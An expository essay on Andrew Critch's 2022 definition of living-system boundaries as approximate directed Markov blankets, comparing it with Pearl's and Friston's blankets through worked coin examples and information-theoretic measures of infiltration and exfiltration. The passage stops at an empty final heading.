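# Critch's definition of agent boundaries as directed Markov blankets

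## Markov blankets before 2022: from Pearl's networks to Friston's organisms

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Someone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, as part of a method for reasoning under uncertainty. From about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators applied it to organisms, treating a cell's surface, for example, as a blanket between the cell's interior and the world. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch used the idea to define the boundary of a living system as an "approximate directed Markov blanket", with one channel for outgoing influence and another for incoming influence.

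### The tools

A Markov chain is a process in which the future depends on the past only through the present. In snakes and ladders the next square depends on the present square and the die, and the route by which the counter arrived makes no difference. With $W_t$ for the state at time $t$,

$$P(W_{t+1}\mid W_t, W_{t-1},\dots,W_0)=P(W_{t+1}\mid W_t).$$

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another, as in rain → wet pavement. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its children are the nodes its own arrows point to. If following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, the diagram can serve as a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete set of values is then the product of each node's probability given its parents.

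Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given a third, $Z$, when $p(x,y\mid z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)$ for every value of $Z$. For example, shoe size and reading skill rise together among schoolchildren, but among children of the same age, shoe size barely predicts reading skill.

Conditional mutual information measures how far two variables fall short of that independence. It is the average number of bits that $X$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z$:

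$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}.$$

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$. If a referee tosses a fair coin and tells the result to two people in separate rooms, learning what one of them heard gives one bit of information about what the other heard. Someone who saw the coin learns nothing more about what the second person heard by finding out what the first heard.

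Extra knowledge can also make two independent variables dependent. Suppose a stairwell lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and lights when the switches are in opposite positions. If each switch is up or down at random, knowing the position of the upstairs switch gives no information about the downstairs one. Someone who can also see the lamp can work out the downstairs position from the upstairs one, and so gains a full bit. This effect explains why Pearl's blanket includes its least obvious members.

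### Pearl's blanket

The Markov blanket of a node in a Bayesian network consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, or co-parents. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain the rule with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm, and six of their variables are enough to show how it works. A burglar ($b$) or a neighbour's cat ($c$) may cause movement ($m$) in a house. Movement may set off the alarm ($a$), and so may a surge in the electricity supply ($e$). If the alarm rings, a neighbour called Gloria may telephone ($g$). The joint probability is

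$$p(b,c,e,m,a,g)=p(b)\,p(c)\,p(e)\,p(m\mid b,c)\,p(a\mid m,e)\,p(g\mid a).$$

The blanket of $m$ is $\{b,c,a,e\}$, which leaves Gloria outside. Now imagine an observer who knows every variable except $m$ and wants the probability of movement. Only two of the six factors contain $m$. The others are constants, and they cancel when the observer rescales the probabilities to add up to one:

$$p(m\mid b,c,e,a,g)\;\propto\;p(m\mid b,c)\,p(a\mid m,e).$$

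Gloria's call has dropped out, and the variables left alongside $m$ are its two parents, its child and its co-parent. The same argument works for any node in any Bayesian network, because a node appears only in its own factor and in those of its children.

The surge belongs in the blanket even though the electricity supply has nothing to do with movement in the house, because the alarm connects them, much as the lamp connects the switches. Suppose that movement has a 10 per cent chance, given what the observer knows about the burglar and the cat, that a surge independently has the same chance, and that the alarm rings whenever either occurs. A ringing alarm raises the probability of movement to about 53 per cent. If the observer then learns that there was a surge, the probability falls back to 10 per cent, because the surge already explains the ringing, but an observer who ignored the surge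 would still put it at 53.

In 1988, Pearl called any set of variables that shields one variable from the rest of the network a "Markov blanket", and he called the smallest such set a "Markov boundary". Bruineberg and colleagues note that later textbooks did not distinguish the two. In either sense, the blanket had a modest use. A modeller could estimate one variable in a network of thousands by looking at a handful of others and disregarding the rest.

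### Friston's organisms

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, put Markov blankets to a much more ambitious use. The paper deals with random dynamical systems, whose states change under fixed laws plus random disturbances. Its central claim is that any such system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity" if it has a Markov blanket and is ergodic. A system is ergodic, roughly, if the share of time it spends in each state settles down in the long run, so that this share can be treated as the probability of finding the system in that state.

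Friston thinks blankets are almost inevitable. Where forces act only over short distances, distant parts of a system cannot affect one another directly, and whatever lies between them forms a blanket. His main example is the surface of a cell. He argues that a candle flame cannot have a blanket, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once.

Friston divides all states into four groups. Internal states are those inside the organism, external states are those beyond it, and the blanket between them consists of sensory states and active states. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), he specifies which groups may influence which, and uses a bacterium as one illustration.

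| States | In the bacterium | Direct influence from | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | the surroundings | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Sensory | the cell surface or membrane | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Active | filaments of the cell's skeleton | internal, sensory, active | external |
| Internal | the rest of the interior | internal, sensory, active | external |

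Internal and external states never act directly on each other. The blanket also has a direction, because external states do not act directly on active states, and internal states do not act directly on sensory states. The interior of the bacterium can change its sensory surface only through its active states. Influence therefore runs in a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external states, which Friston likens to the cycle of perception and action.

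To support the claim that blankets arise by themselves, the 2013 paper simulates a "primordial soup" of particles that push, pull and chemically affect their near neighbours. A third of the particles cannot affect the others chemically. At the end of the run, Friston tabulates which particles are chemically affecting which and takes the eight most densely coupled as the internal states. Following Pearl's rule, he takes their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. He labels the blanket particles with external parents sensory and the rest active. Plotted in space, the blanket particles surround the eight internal ones rather like a membrane.

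*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), which Friston co-wrote, went further, concluding that "any living system is a Markov blanketed system". Friston's 2019 monograph extends the idea beyond living things. He assumes that anything that exists must have internal states that are statistically separable from external ones, and so must have a blanket. Blankets are then nested inside one another, from planets through cities and brains down to single cells. These claims are part of Friston's free energy principle, according to which such systems behave as if they were inferring the causes of their sensations.

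### A property of the model or of the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that the term "Markov blanket" changed its meaning. They distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets" by analogy with a map and the land it shows. A Pearl blanket is like a contour line, which is a feature of the map, because it belongs to the graph that a modeller has drawn. Much of the literature after 2013 instead treats the blanket like a river, which is a feature of the land, as something that the organism has and would die without. They hold that no theorem about conditional independence justifies that change. Friston's diagram is also a loop, whereas Pearl defined blankets for graphs without loops.

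Critics can point to several choices Friston made in his soup simulation. He set the number of internal particles at eight. His table recorded chemical influence but left out the mechanical forces also at work in the simulation, and a different threshold for counting two particles as coupled would have produced a different table.

Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A motor command from the patient's brain and a tap from the doctor's hammer can each fire the same spinal neurons, which then move the leg. If the motor command is the internal state, the firing of the spinal neurons is its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so by Pearl's rule the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because the movement of the leg is then the child and anyone who kicks the leg becomes a co-parent. One could simply exclude co-parents, but the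 resulting set would no longer guarantee conditional independence, which was the reason for using a blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues think a defender only makes matters worse by replying that the graph is too crude because the hammer actually strikes a tendon. A finer graph has a different blanket, one can always find a cause still closer to the brain, and the right graph depends on the modeller's data and purposes. Anyone who wants the blanket to be a real boundary in nature has to argue separately that one graph is privileged, and the blanket itself then contributes little to the case.

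*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 35 commentaries on the article. In one of them, *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021), a co-author of Friston's, denies that there are two kinds of blanket. Ramstead argues that Pearl studied static networks and Friston studies systems that change over time, but both use the same mathematical object, which can have different properties in different settings. For instance, there are no natural numbers between 1 and 2, but there are infinitely many real numbers. Ramstead adds that the free energy principle is physics and makes no metaphysical claim, and that its blankets are scientific models of organisms' boundaries that researchers can test and improve.

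Whether there are one or two mathematical objects seems to matter less than Ramstead suggests, because the hammer is part of the patient's Markov blanket either way. His appeal to models also concedes a good deal. Bruineberg and colleagues had already said that treating blankets as modelling tools is less problematic, but also less interesting. They also quote an earlier paper, with Ramstead as first author, that called its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". If blankets are only modelling tools, two scientists with different purposes can draw different boundaries around the same organism without either being mistaken. A neuroscientist can accept that, but it is a more serious problem for someone who wants boundaries to settle disputes.

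### What Critch wanted a boundary for

Critch came to the subject from game theory. His *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, starts with boundaries as a concept he thinks is missing from utility theory and works towards AI alignment and the risk of human extinction. His standard examples of a boundary are a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. He uses "living system" broadly enough to include households and nations.

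The missing idea concerns bargaining. Game theory represents what each party wants by a utility function, but under the standard axioms, if $u$ describes someone's preferences, so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$. The function therefore has no zero point to mark where the party has neither gained nor lost. Bargaining theories such as John Nash's add one by assuming a fixed disagreement point, the outcome each party falls back on if the talks fail.

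Critch points out that how people behave during a negotiation can change the fallback, which is what each side is left with if there is no deal. Someone who is threatened in a business negotiation may have the other side arrested, whereas without the threat both would have gone home. The fallback stays constant only if something protects it, and for many people that protection is a home that others leave alone. So the boundary has to be in place before the bargaining starts, because it fixes the fallback.

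A boundary can do this only if the parties can identify it without first agreeing on what is good. Critch therefore hopes that boundaries have "a (relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning" (*«Boundaries», Part 3a*). He proposes to define them using mutual information and Pearl's account of causation, which people can apply without sharing any particular preference. He also conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries. He labels this speculation but suspects there is a theorem behind it.

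Critch most wants to apply a definition of boundaries to AI. He considers humanity a living system and wants AI systems to respect its efforts to preserve itself. He lists eight problems in AI safety that he thinks a good definition would help with, including how to confine an AI system to a few permitted output channels and how to build a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

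The knee-jerk example matters for this programme because, if the position of a blanket depends on who drew the graph, two neighbours with different models of the same yard can still disagree about where its boundary is. Critch avoids this by defining the boundary over the complete state of the world instead of over anyone's simplified model of it.

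## The 2022 definition, step by step

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system by four properties:

- (a) It is part of the world.
- (b) One of its subsystems, the boundary, approximately separates another, the viscera, from causal contact with the rest of the world.
- (c) The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
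- (d) The boundary and the viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties, this one included.

Critch calls the state of the system's inside its "viscera". He expects systems that act to keep themselves going to be common, because they tend to last.

### Part of the world

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain. Its state $W_t$ describes everything at time $t$, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The transition function and a starting distribution together determine a probability distribution $\varphi$ over entire histories. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that either would make the concept useless.

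He then rewrites each world state as four components, the viscera $V$, the active boundary $A$, the passive boundary $P$ and the environment $E$:

$$W_t \;\longleftrightarrow\; (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t).$$

The rewriting must be one-to-one, so that it leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. This restricts the definition to worlds where every combination of the four components is a possible state. A world with sixteen states could consist of four coins, but a world with seven states could not be split into smaller components.

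The components don't have to be regions of space. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Scott Garrabrant, 2022) distinguishes between identifying an agent by listing the atoms inside it and identifying it by specifying the states it can be in. Garrabrant prefers the second approach because it also works for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, none of which has a fixed list of atoms. In reply, Critch agreed that the distinction matters and said he wanted his own term to cover social boundaries, which often don't follow the division of the world into particles.

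### The missing arrows

Properties (b) and (c) concern which components can directly influence which others from one time step to the next. Critch's causal diagram omits the same four arrows as Friston's partition. For example, in a household that deals with the street only by post, the residents would be the viscera, the letterbox for incoming post would be the passive boundary, and a tray of letters awaiting collection would be the active boundary.

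| Missing arrow | What it would mean for the household |
|---|---|
| $E \to V$ | A resident hears shouting in the street through the wall |
| $E \to A$ | A passer-by alters a letter in the tray |
| $V \to E$ | A neighbour overhears the residents through the wall |
| $V \to P$ | A resident slips a note into the letterbox from inside |

All the other arrows may be present. The street and the residents can still affect each other, but only through the boundary, which takes at least two time steps.

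*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language summary of Critch's post, describes the same pattern in a human body. Light affects the brain through the eyes, and other people learn what someone thinks from what that person says and does. The summary also notes that real bodies leak, since viruses get past a person's defences and brain waves spread into the surroundings.

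Garrabrant most admired the arrows in Critch's formalism. It resembles his own Cartesian frames, which divide the world into an agent and its environment, but Critch adds time and splits the agent into boundary and viscera. In a comment under Critch's post, Garrabrant wrote that he had been thinking about boundaries too symmetrically. If a boundary separates the viscera from the environment, it also separates the environment from the viscera, so separation alone has no direction. He already knew that thinking this way was a mistake, but he learned from Critch's post how important the mistake was.

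### Infiltration and exfiltration

Since real boundaries leak, Critch needs to measure how far the four arrows are from being absent. He uses conditional mutual information, with one measure for each direction:

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\varphi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\varphi)=\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

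Infiltration is the number of bits that the environment provides about the system's next viscera and active boundary to someone who already knows the system's present state. It covers the arrows from $E$ to $V$ and from $E$ to $A$. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the viscera provide about the next environment and passive boundary to someone who already knows the present environment and boundary. It covers the arrows from $V$ to $E$ and from $V$ to $P$. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, low infiltration protects a system's free will and low exfiltration protects its privacy.

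"Agg" stands for any way of combining the values at different times, such as a mean or a maximum. If one bit leaks in at a single step out of a thousand, the mean is 0.001 bits but the maximum is 1 bit. A maximum seems better suited to a cell membrane, because bursting once is enough for it to fail. Critch doesn't set a threshold above which a boundary stops counting as one.

The definition uses conditional mutual information because two systems can share information without exchanging any. Schreiber observed in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) that ordinary mutual information between one system's present state and another's later state may reflect only a common history or common inputs, and he proposed a directed measure, transfer entropy, to correct for this. At each time step, infiltration is a transfer entropy from the environment to the viscera and active boundary, also conditioned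 on the passive boundary.

### Four coins

Critch gives no numerical example, but four coins are enough to make one. Let $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ each be heads or tails, and let a prime mark the next time step. Someone tosses $E$ afresh at every step, and the others copy:

$$P'=E,\qquad V'=P,\qquad A'=V.$$

Each toss therefore appears in the passive boundary after one step, in the viscera after two and in the active boundary after three. Anyone who knows $V$, $A$ and $P$ can predict $V'$ and $A'$ exactly, so knowing $E$ as well adds nothing, and infiltration is 0. Exfiltration is also 0, because $P'$ is a copy of $E$ and $E'$ is a new toss, so $V$ doesn't help to predict either.

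Now make the boundary leak. At each step, with probability $\varepsilon$, $V'$ copies $E$ instead of $P$. An observer who knows only $V$, $A$ and $P$ expects $V'$ to differ from $P$ with probability $\varepsilon/2$, because direct copying happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and $E$ differs from $P$ half the time. The observer's uncertainty is $h(\varepsilon/2)$ bits, where

$$h(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

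is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about an event of probability $x$. An observer who also sees $E$ has no uncertainty when $E$ matches $P$ and $h(\varepsilon)$ bits when it doesn't, which averages $h(\varepsilon)/2$. Infiltration is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Infil}=h(\varepsilon/2)-\tfrac12\,h(\varepsilon).$$

This is about 0.052 bits at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 0.31 bits at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 1 bit at $\varepsilon=1$. Exfiltration stays at 0 because the leak runs only inward.

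Infiltration is close to an earlier measure from biology. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) calculate $I(S';E\mid S)$, where $S$ is the state of the whole system, to find out which collections of parts count as individuals. They call a system "informationally closed" when this quantity is zero. If $S$ consists of $V$, $A$ and $P$, the quantity is one bit for the coin system even without the leak, because $P'$ reveals $E$. By that standard, a system that perceives anything new is open. Critch leaves $P'$ out of infiltration, so information can enter through the passive boundary without counting as infiltration.

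Krakauer and colleagues also warn that zero flow does not imply causal independence, and the same holds for infiltration. Suppose someone tosses $E$ once and never again. After the first step, $P$ always matches $E$, so infiltration is 0 even if $V$ copies $E$ directly at every step. The forbidden arrow exists, but it adds no information beyond what the system's own state already contains. The measures therefore depend on $\varphi$ as well as on the arrows.

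They also depend on the length of a time step. With fresh tosses and no leak, an observer who looks only at every second step measures 1 bit of infiltration instead of 0, because the toss passes through $P$ into $V$ between looks. Nothing in the world has changed. Critch mentions that later work could add a parameter for the resolution of time, but he doesn't think it crucial. The coin example suggests that it is, because a boundary can look intact only to an observer whose steps are shorter than the time influence takes to cross it.

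More broadly, Garrabrant is suspicious of any model in which a thing persists along a single line of time, especially a model of boundaries. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about one set of facts screening off another, so a theory that takes time as given may be assuming part of what it should explain. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he suggests that the history of an agent's development might count as part of its boundary. He offers no replacement, though, and grants that saying something interesting with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing.

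### Dividing the boundary in two

Garrabrant also doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into active and passive parts. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment, so the two could overlap.

Critch replied that his wording already allowed for mixed cases, since he had described the active boundary as the features "primarily controlled by the viscera" and the passive boundary as those controlled primarily by the environment. He suggested that once the boundary has been broken down into many small features, one could use Shapley values to assign each feature to the active or passive boundary. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit among contributors by giving each the average of what it adds over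 every order in which they could join. Here the contributors would be the viscera and the environment, and the credit would be for controlling the feature.

The stairwell lamp with two switches is a hard case for this method. Suppose one switch is in the viscera, the other is in the environment, each is set at random, and the lamp is a feature of the boundary. Critch didn't specify how to measure control, but mutual information is a natural choice. Neither switch alone provides any information about the lamp, but each provides one bit once the other is known. The switches therefore tie, with a Shapley value of half a bit each. Breaking the tie arbitrarily doesn't restore a clean boundary, because infiltration is 1 bit if the lamp is in $A$ and exfiltration is 1 bit if it is in $P$.

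Garrabrant had been commenting on an older draft. In his response, he accepted that a rule could force every feature to one side or the other, but he expected some features to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. He found the forced division "a little too approximate" for his taste. He added that when he called parts of the model "wrong", he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different.

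### Decision rules

For property (d), Critch needs a way to describe what the system does as a decision. He defines a decision rule as any function that takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary and returns a probability distribution over the next viscera and active boundary:

$$r:\ \mathcal V\times\mathcal A\times\mathcal P\ \to\ \Delta(\mathcal V\times\mathcal A).$$

The script letters are the sets of possible states, and $\Delta$ means "probability distributions over". A rule might be to update beliefs on new evidence and then pick an action with high expected utility. Critch thinks a rule of settling for something good enough is more realistic. The definition allows both, because any function with the right inputs and outputs will do.

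A decision rule does not take $E$ as an input. The system's actual next step may depend on all four components, so a decision rule is usually a little wrong. Its counterpart, the situation rule, predicts the next passive boundary and environment from the present $A$, $P$ and $E$, without using the viscera. A decision rule can be exactly right only if infiltration is zero, and a situation rule only if exfiltration is zero.

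Critch calls the gap between a rule and reality its description error. He leaves the exact measure open, but requires it to be zero exactly when the rule matches the true transition probabilities. It follows that zero error implies zero infiltration. To see this, write $x$ for the system's present state $(v,a,p)$ and $y$ for the next viscera and active boundary $(v',a')$. Let $T(y\mid x,e)$ be the true probability of $y$. If the error is zero, then

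$$T(y\mid x,e)=r(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } e.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $e$, so $y$ and the environment are conditionally independent given $x$. Their conditional mutual information is therefore zero at every step, and so is any mean or maximum of it.

One of Critch's two suggested measures gives a more exact result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log_2(T/r)$, or roughly how many bits of extra surprise someone suffers by relying on $r$ when the truth is $T$. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of $y$ for an observer who knows $x$ but not $e$. Then, averaging over everything that can happen at a given step,

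$$\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac{T(y\mid x,e)}{r(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac{T(y\mid x,e)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac{q(y\mid x)}{r(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the infiltration at that step, which doesn't depend on the choice of rule. The second term is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero when $r=q$. The smallest achievable error therefore equals the infiltration. If $q$ changes over time, a single fixed rule can't match it at every step, so the infiltration is only a lower bound on its error.

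In the leaking coin system with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best rule predicts that $V'$ will match $P$ with probability 0.95, and its error is the 0.052 bits of infiltration. A rule that puts the probability at 0.9 has an error of about 0.076 bits. A rule that always predicts a match has an infinite error, because it gives zero probability to a mismatch, which sometimes happens. Critch also suggests the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, if heads and tails are one unit apart, the rule that always predicts a match has an average error of only 0.05.

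The KL result fits a more general pattern. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, compare a system with the closest model in which certain arrows are missing. They show that when the missing arrow runs from one element to another, the smallest KL divergence is the transfer entropy along that arrow, given all the other elements. They also show that these transfer entropies don't simply add up. Suppose two units start at random, and both then take the value 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. Each unit transfers one bit to the other, yet in total the past provides only one bit about the present. For the same reason, one bit of infiltration and one bit of exfiltration need not amount to two bits of leakage.

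### Perpetuating itself

Property (d) is circular by design, because the process has to maintain the properties that make it a decision process. Critch handles this by combining the description error over a stretch of time. If the total is small, he calls the rule a good fit for that stretch. A good fit means that infiltration has stayed low, so the boundary has remained fairly intact, and that the system's own choices haven't made the rule false.

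For example, a simple rule may predict very well how a moth flies towards a flame, but it fails once the moth burns, so it is a bad fit for the whole night. Similarly, if a situation rule goes on working, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to continue, and Critch suggests treating this as a definition of a niche. For the organism to survive, neither rule may make itself or the other too inaccurate in the future.

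The moth also shows why a low error is not evidence of good decisions, a point Critch stresses. The error measures how well the rule predicts the system, and even a perfectly predictable system can make bad decisions.

Critch concludes that when a rule is a good fit, its decisions will perpetuate the four properties, but this seems hasty. Suppose that in the four-coin example without the leak, $E'$ copies $A$ half the time instead of always being a fresh toss, so that actions have some effect. Infiltration and exfiltration are still zero, and the rule "copy $P$ into $V$ and $V$ into $A$" always describes the system without error. The coins pass every formal test, but the system's laws guarantee the rule whatever the coins do. A cell that constantly repairs its membrane would also pass these tests. Telling the two apart requires knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently,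 which description error doesn't measure.

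## How the definition differs from Friston's blanket

Critch had finished two drafts of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* when he came across a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston on active inference, Friston's theory of perception and action. Page 44 had a diagram almost identical to his own, and the book's boundaries, like his, enclosed communities as well as single organisms. He found the resemblance encouraging but kept his own mathematics. He found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, and Pearl's causal diagrams easier to use in decision theory.

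### Minimising free energy

Critch's main disagreement with the book is over its assumption that organisms minimise free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensory states are, according to a model of how the outside world produces them. A system can lower it by forming better estimates of what is outside, or by acting so that its senses receive what the model predicts.

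Critch calls this assumption "a crucial mistake" and gives three reasons. He thinks many organisms settle for something good enough and don't minimise anything. A theory in which every organism minimises energy leaves out bargains that let organisms save energy and spend it on other goals. He also thinks organisms are more likely to exist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they minimise surprise.

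The point about bargains seems to confuse free energy with physical energy. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, define free energy as the negative of a lower bound on the evidence for a model. This statistical quantity has no direct connection with calories. Two animals that agree not to fight may save a lot of food without changing their free energy in any particular direction.

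Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, also have a reply to the point about settling for good enough. Let $o$, $a$ and $\mu$ be the paths that the sensory, active and internal states take over some period. Then

$$P(a,\mu\mid o)=\frac{P(o,a,\mu)}{P(o)}.$$

For a given sensory path, $P(o)$ is fixed, so the most likely behaviour is the one with the highest $P(o,a,\mu)$, which they call the evidence for the model. They describe this as a "tautology". It applies equally to an organism that optimises and one that settles for good enough, because the model only describes what each tends to do.

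In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) describe living systems as ones that, at a randomly chosen time, will be in one of their characteristic states. If an organism characteristically makes decisions, avoiding surprising states is nearly the same as persisting as a decision-maker.

These replies work by making the principle very weak. If it is true of whatever a system tends to do, it can't explain why some systems last and others don't. It also does little to help Critch define when one living system has failed to respect another. He concluded that active inference wasn't quite right for expressing respect for boundaries as a moral precept, and the tautology gives him no reason to reconsider.

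### One moment, one step or a whole path

The mathematical differences don't depend on free energy. Friston's usual condition, which Parr and colleagues adopt, concerns a single moment. In Critch's letters, with $\perp$ for independence,

$$V_t\perp E_t\mid A_t,P_t .$$

The condition applies to the system's steady state, the probability distribution to which it returns after a disturbance.

Later versions apply the condition to whole paths. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, require the complete history of the inside to be independent of the complete history of the outside, given the complete history of the boundary:

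$$V_{0:T}\perp E_{0:T}\mid A_{0:T},P_{0:T}.$$

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) likewise applies blankets to paths and not to steady states.

Critch's infiltration and exfiltration concern the step from one moment to the next. A few systems made of fair coins show how much the three kinds of condition can differ. Exfiltration is zero in all of these systems, and the boundary stays blank except where noted in the table.

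| System | Bits $V$ and $E$ share at one moment, given the boundary | Infiltration | Bits the paths of $V$ and $E$ share, given the boundary's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old bit: $V$ and $E$ both store the result of one toss made long ago | 1 | 0 | 1 in total |
| Copied toss: $E$ is a new toss at every step, and $V'=E$ | 0 | 1 | 1 per step |
| Shared toss: at every step one new toss sets both $V'$ and $E'$ | 1 | 0 | 1 per step |
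| Altered action: $E$ is a new toss at every step, $A'=E$, and $V$ never changes | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the old bit, $V$ already determines $V'$, so $E$ adds no information about $V'$ and infiltration is zero. Yet $V$ and $E$ always match, and conditioning on the blank boundary doesn't remove this dependence. With the copied toss, $V$ holds the previous toss and $E$ holds a new one, so the two are independent at any given moment, even though the environment writes directly into the viscera at every step. A system can therefore pass either the same-moment test or Critch's while failing the other.

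*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) points out a similar gap within Friston's theory, between the same-moment condition and the rules about which states influence which. In general, neither implies the other. The same-moment condition also has no direction.

The altered action shows that the path condition has no direction either. It is like a passer-by rewriting the letters in a household's outgoing tray. The rewriting counts as infiltration, but it doesn't violate the path condition, which treats the tray and the letterbox as one blanket. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa specify the direction separately, with equations in which external states don't directly influence active ones.

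### From steps to paths

Critch's conditions do lead to the path condition if two further assumptions hold. Suppose that:

- infiltration and exfiltration are zero at every step;
- the noise on the two sides is independent, so that, given the whole present state, $(V',A')$ and $(P',E')$ are independent;
- $V_0$ and $E_0$ are independent given $A_0$ and $P_0$.

In a Markov chain, the probability of a complete history is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each step. Independent noise splits each step into one factor for $(v',a')$ and one for $(p',e')$. Zero infiltration removes $e$ from the conditions of the first factor, and zero exfiltration removes $v$ from those of the second. The probability of the history is then

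$$p(a_0,p_0)\,p(v_0\mid a_0,p_0)\,p(e_0\mid a_0,p_0)\prod_{t}p(v_{t+1},a_{t+1}\mid v_t,a_t,p_t)\;p(p_{t+1},e_{t+1}\mid a_t,p_t,e_t).$$

No factor contains both a $v$ and an $e$, so the product of the factors is a function of the viscera's and boundary's paths multiplied by a function of the environment's and boundary's paths. For any given boundary path, the first function depends only on the viscera's path and the second only on the environment's, so those two paths are independent.

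Each assumption is needed, because the path condition fails in three systems that each violate only one of them. The old bit violates the assumption about the starting state, the shared toss violates the one about noise, and the copied toss violates zero infiltration.

Friston's approach needs much the same assumptions as Critch's. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa derive their path blanket from the absence of certain influences and from independent noise, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) treats the initial states as known along with the blanket's path. The two approaches are therefore nearly the same for paths, but Critch adds a measure of how much a boundary leaks at each step, and in which direction.

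### Shared memories

The old bit is a very simple memory, and memory is the main objection that Rosas and colleagues bring against same-moment blankets. Their argument uses the data processing inequality. If $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)=I(X;Z).$$

In words, $X$ can't share more information with $Y$ than it shares with $Z$. For a same-moment blanket this becomes

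$$I(V_t;E_t)\le I(V_t;A_t,P_t),$$

so the inside can't know anything about the outside that the boundary doesn't reflect at that moment. People obviously can. Someone who has memorised a friend's telephone number still knows it when nothing in sight or hearing gives any hint of it.

Parr and colleagues try to reconcile blankets with memory. They argue that internal and external variables are independent given the blanket only at the steady state, and that an observation temporarily moves the system away from that state. They simulated a system with one internal, one blanket and one external variable 512 times from the same starting values. On the way to the steady state, the internal and external variables became dependent given the blanket, and the dependence then faded. They interpret this temporary dependence as memory.

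This doesn't seem to answer the objection. The simulation describes what an observer who knows how the system started should expect, whereas the steady state averages over everything that might have happened. At a random moment in ordinary life, people still know their friends' correct phone numbers. That dependence between memory and the world is part of the steady state itself, and a same-moment blanket rules it out.

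A more convincing answer is to condition on the history of the sensory and active states, not just their present values. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to expect independence given the present states, but that it holds under mild assumptions given their history. In the telephone number example, that history includes the number the person heard.

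Critch's conditions avoid the objection without using histories. A comment on LessWrong in 2024 suggested as much, on the grounds that his conditions relate different times and so set no clear limit on what $V$ and $E$ share. Applying the data processing inequality to zero infiltration and zero exfiltration gives

$$I(E_t;V_{t+1},A_{t+1})\le I(E_t;V_t,A_t,P_t),$$

$$I(V_t;P_{t+1},E_{t+1})\le I(V_t;A_t,P_t,E_t).$$

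The right-hand side of each line already includes whatever $V_t$ and $E_t$ share. The first line only prevents the system's next state from carrying more information about the present environment than its present state does. With the old bit, the same-moment inequality would require 1 to be no greater than 0, while both of Critch's require only that 1 be no greater than 1. Two systems can therefore share any amount of memory without breaching a boundary in his sense.

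### Causal blankets

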